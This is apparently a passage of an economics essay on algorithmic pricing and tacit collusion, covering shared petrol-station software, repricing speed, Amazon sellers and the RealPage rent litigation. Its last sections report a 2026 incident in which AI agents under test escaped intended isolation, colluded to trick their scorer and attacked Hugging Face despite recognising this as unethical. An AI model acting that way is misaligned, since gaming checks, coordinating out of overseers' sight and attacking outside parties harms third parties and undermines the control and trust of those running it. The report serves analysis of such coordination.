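Suppose the two stations in a town buy their pricing software from the same supplier. They then run the same program, and two copies can keep prices high without any beliefs, as the matching bandit programs did in simulations. But the stations may also share an expectation, because the supplier told both managers that its customers do well when they avoid price wars, or trained the program on markets where rivals matched each other's prices. Each station would then expect the other to respond to a price increase as the supplier's advice or training data suggested, and this shared expectation would work much like a common prior.

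Both explanations predict that margins rise when both stations adopt and stay the same when only one does. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need some towns where the stations run the same program without expecting each other to run it, and others where the stations share an expectation but run different programs. Researchers cannot identify either kind of town from the German data because the data don't include which software each station uses.

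Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. This would show whether margins rise more when rivals use the same supplier, but not why, because stations that share a supplier would tend to share both the program and the expectation.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay, whose work Lee counts among the field evidence, frequently recorded prices at five large online retailers with unequal pricing technology. Two could change their prices once a week, one once a day, and two within each hour. According to Lee, Brown and MacKay show that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster technology.

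*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains how prices can stay above the competitive level without collusion when one firm changes its prices faster than another. The slower firm knows that its rival can quickly undercut any price it sets, so it has less reason to compete on price. It charges more than the competitive price and accepts losing some customers. The faster firm then charges slightly less than the slower one, but still more than it would under ordinary competition.

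This resembles the earlier example of a patient language-model agent that held its price at 1.65 while an impatient rival charged slightly less. The slower seller's plan to lead with a high price depends on the faster seller wanting profit. If the faster seller wanted market share and charged 1.30 whatever happened, the slower one would earn about a fifth less at 1.65 than at 1.41, its best response. If the slower seller could choose only between 1.65 and the competitive price of 1.47, it should choose 1.65 only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival wants profit.

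Doubt about objectives can therefore lower prices even without threats. How often retailers can change their prices shows which of them can lead, but not how confident the leader is about the follower's objectives.

The German results fit this mechanism poorly, since margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software. Stations without it may already have been able to change prices several times a day, so the difference in speed would have been small. The method of identifying adopters could also hide an effect, because a station that changed its pricing habits for another reason would count as an adopter.

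### Repricing on Amazon

Evidence from Amazon is closer to the two booksellers' situation because many independent sellers compete there on the same products. Lee cites a 2022 study in which Musolff documents repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. These patterns may show how a seller's price responds to a rival's, but several objectives could produce the same response. A program that raises its price when its rival does may be maximising long-run profit or following a rule that someone wrote without considering the rival's aims.

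Learning from scratch would also be slow, even on Amazon. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that by 2018 the average product's price there changed every ten minutes. At that pace, the simulated Q-learning programs would typically have needed about 16 years to learn. Any deployed programs that have learned to collude probably started from historical data or used a faster method.

British investigators found that poster retailers on Amazon had agreed to coordinate their prices and used simple pricing algorithms to do it, so in at least this case the sellers had no need to infer each other's aims. Someone who saw only the prices might have mistaken their explicit agreement for tacit collusion.

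### Shared data in the RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026) carries a statement by the attorney general of Oregon, which is suing the company. According to the lawsuit, landlords had to give RealPage their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly pooled this information to recommend rents and pressed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

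Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of directly. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) lists similar claims about hotels and about payments by health insurers.

If the allegations are right, the pooled data would have reduced several kinds of uncertainty landlords had about each other. A landlord that lowers its rent because many of its flats will soon be empty can look like one that is undercutting the collusive rent, but rivals with data on upcoming vacancies can see the reason. Data on discounts also make secret rent cuts easier to detect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls from 0.83 when rivals detect one in ten secret cuts to 1/3 when they detect all of them.

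None of these data include a landlord's objective. A landlord that expects its competitors to accept the recommended rents automatically does not need to know why they do so.

The US Justice Department settled its own case against RealPage in November 2025. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) reports that RealPage accepted three years of monitoring and limits on its use of non-public data. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any confidential data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competing users' prices. A later Justice Department filing refers to the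 judgment as entered. These terms restrict the shared data but don't stop competing landlords from using the same software.

Other cases continue. A federal court in North Carolina has refused to dismiss the states' claims despite the DOJ's settlement with RealPage, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth about $360 million between renters and landlords. The approval ends the lawsuit only for the defendants that settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. According to *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, from the Swedish outlet Realtid, 41 defendants settled and the case against RealPage continues. The landlords deny doing anything illegal, and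 the settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents.

### Coordination among agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant them to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated took part in the attack.

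One company ran all of these agents on the same kind of task, so they did not belong to independent firms. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents also had similar aims. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that many of them could not complete their tasks in the intended way. Those agents shared the objective of tricking the test's automated scorer into passing them. One agent guessed, before it had contacted any others, that "other agents may solve same or related tasks". Some later identified others with exactly the same task and worked with them as duplicates.

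The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They drew this conclusion from a paper about the test, but OpenAI's version did not include that check. The belief still gave them all the same reason to work together. A supplier's description of a market might similarly give its customers a shared reason to work together, whether or not the description was accurate.

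The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they joined the attack. In a short summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked. Others hoped to find solutions to their own tasks or to gain resources that the group could use. The full report adds that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

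Some agents even risked failing their own task to obtain information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose by cooperating alone.

Much less is known about why other agents stayed out. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent joined, so at most about 50 held back. Most of the roughly 500 that took no part were probably not running then. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quote its account of one agent that concluded another agent's activity was malicious and refused to join.

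The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale against the wishes of the company running them. It is weak evidence that agents can do so when they doubt each other's aims, because these agents could tell each other their tasks and were mostly right to think they wanted the same thing. Training may also have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases.

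The investigators' account has limits. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### What no field study has measured

None of these studies recorded what a seller or its software believed about a rival's objective. The petrol study also did not record what the stations' software was maximising. Suppliers describe their software as seeking profit, but a manager might have limited how far it could cut prices or set it to protect sales.

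None of these studies compared sellers that had been told a rival's objective with similar sellers that had not. Software adoption, repricing speed and data sharing can all affect what a firm expects of its rivals, but each also changes what the firm can do. If prices rise after such a change, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new expectations.

The tests for punishment are also incomplete. The German stations matched price cuts more often, but the researchers could not force one program to undercut its rivals, as experimenters did in the simulations, and then measure whether it lost money over the following weeks.

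The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident come closest to a record of agents' beliefs, since many agents wrote down what they thought the others were doing. But the investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it with different information about the other agents' aims.
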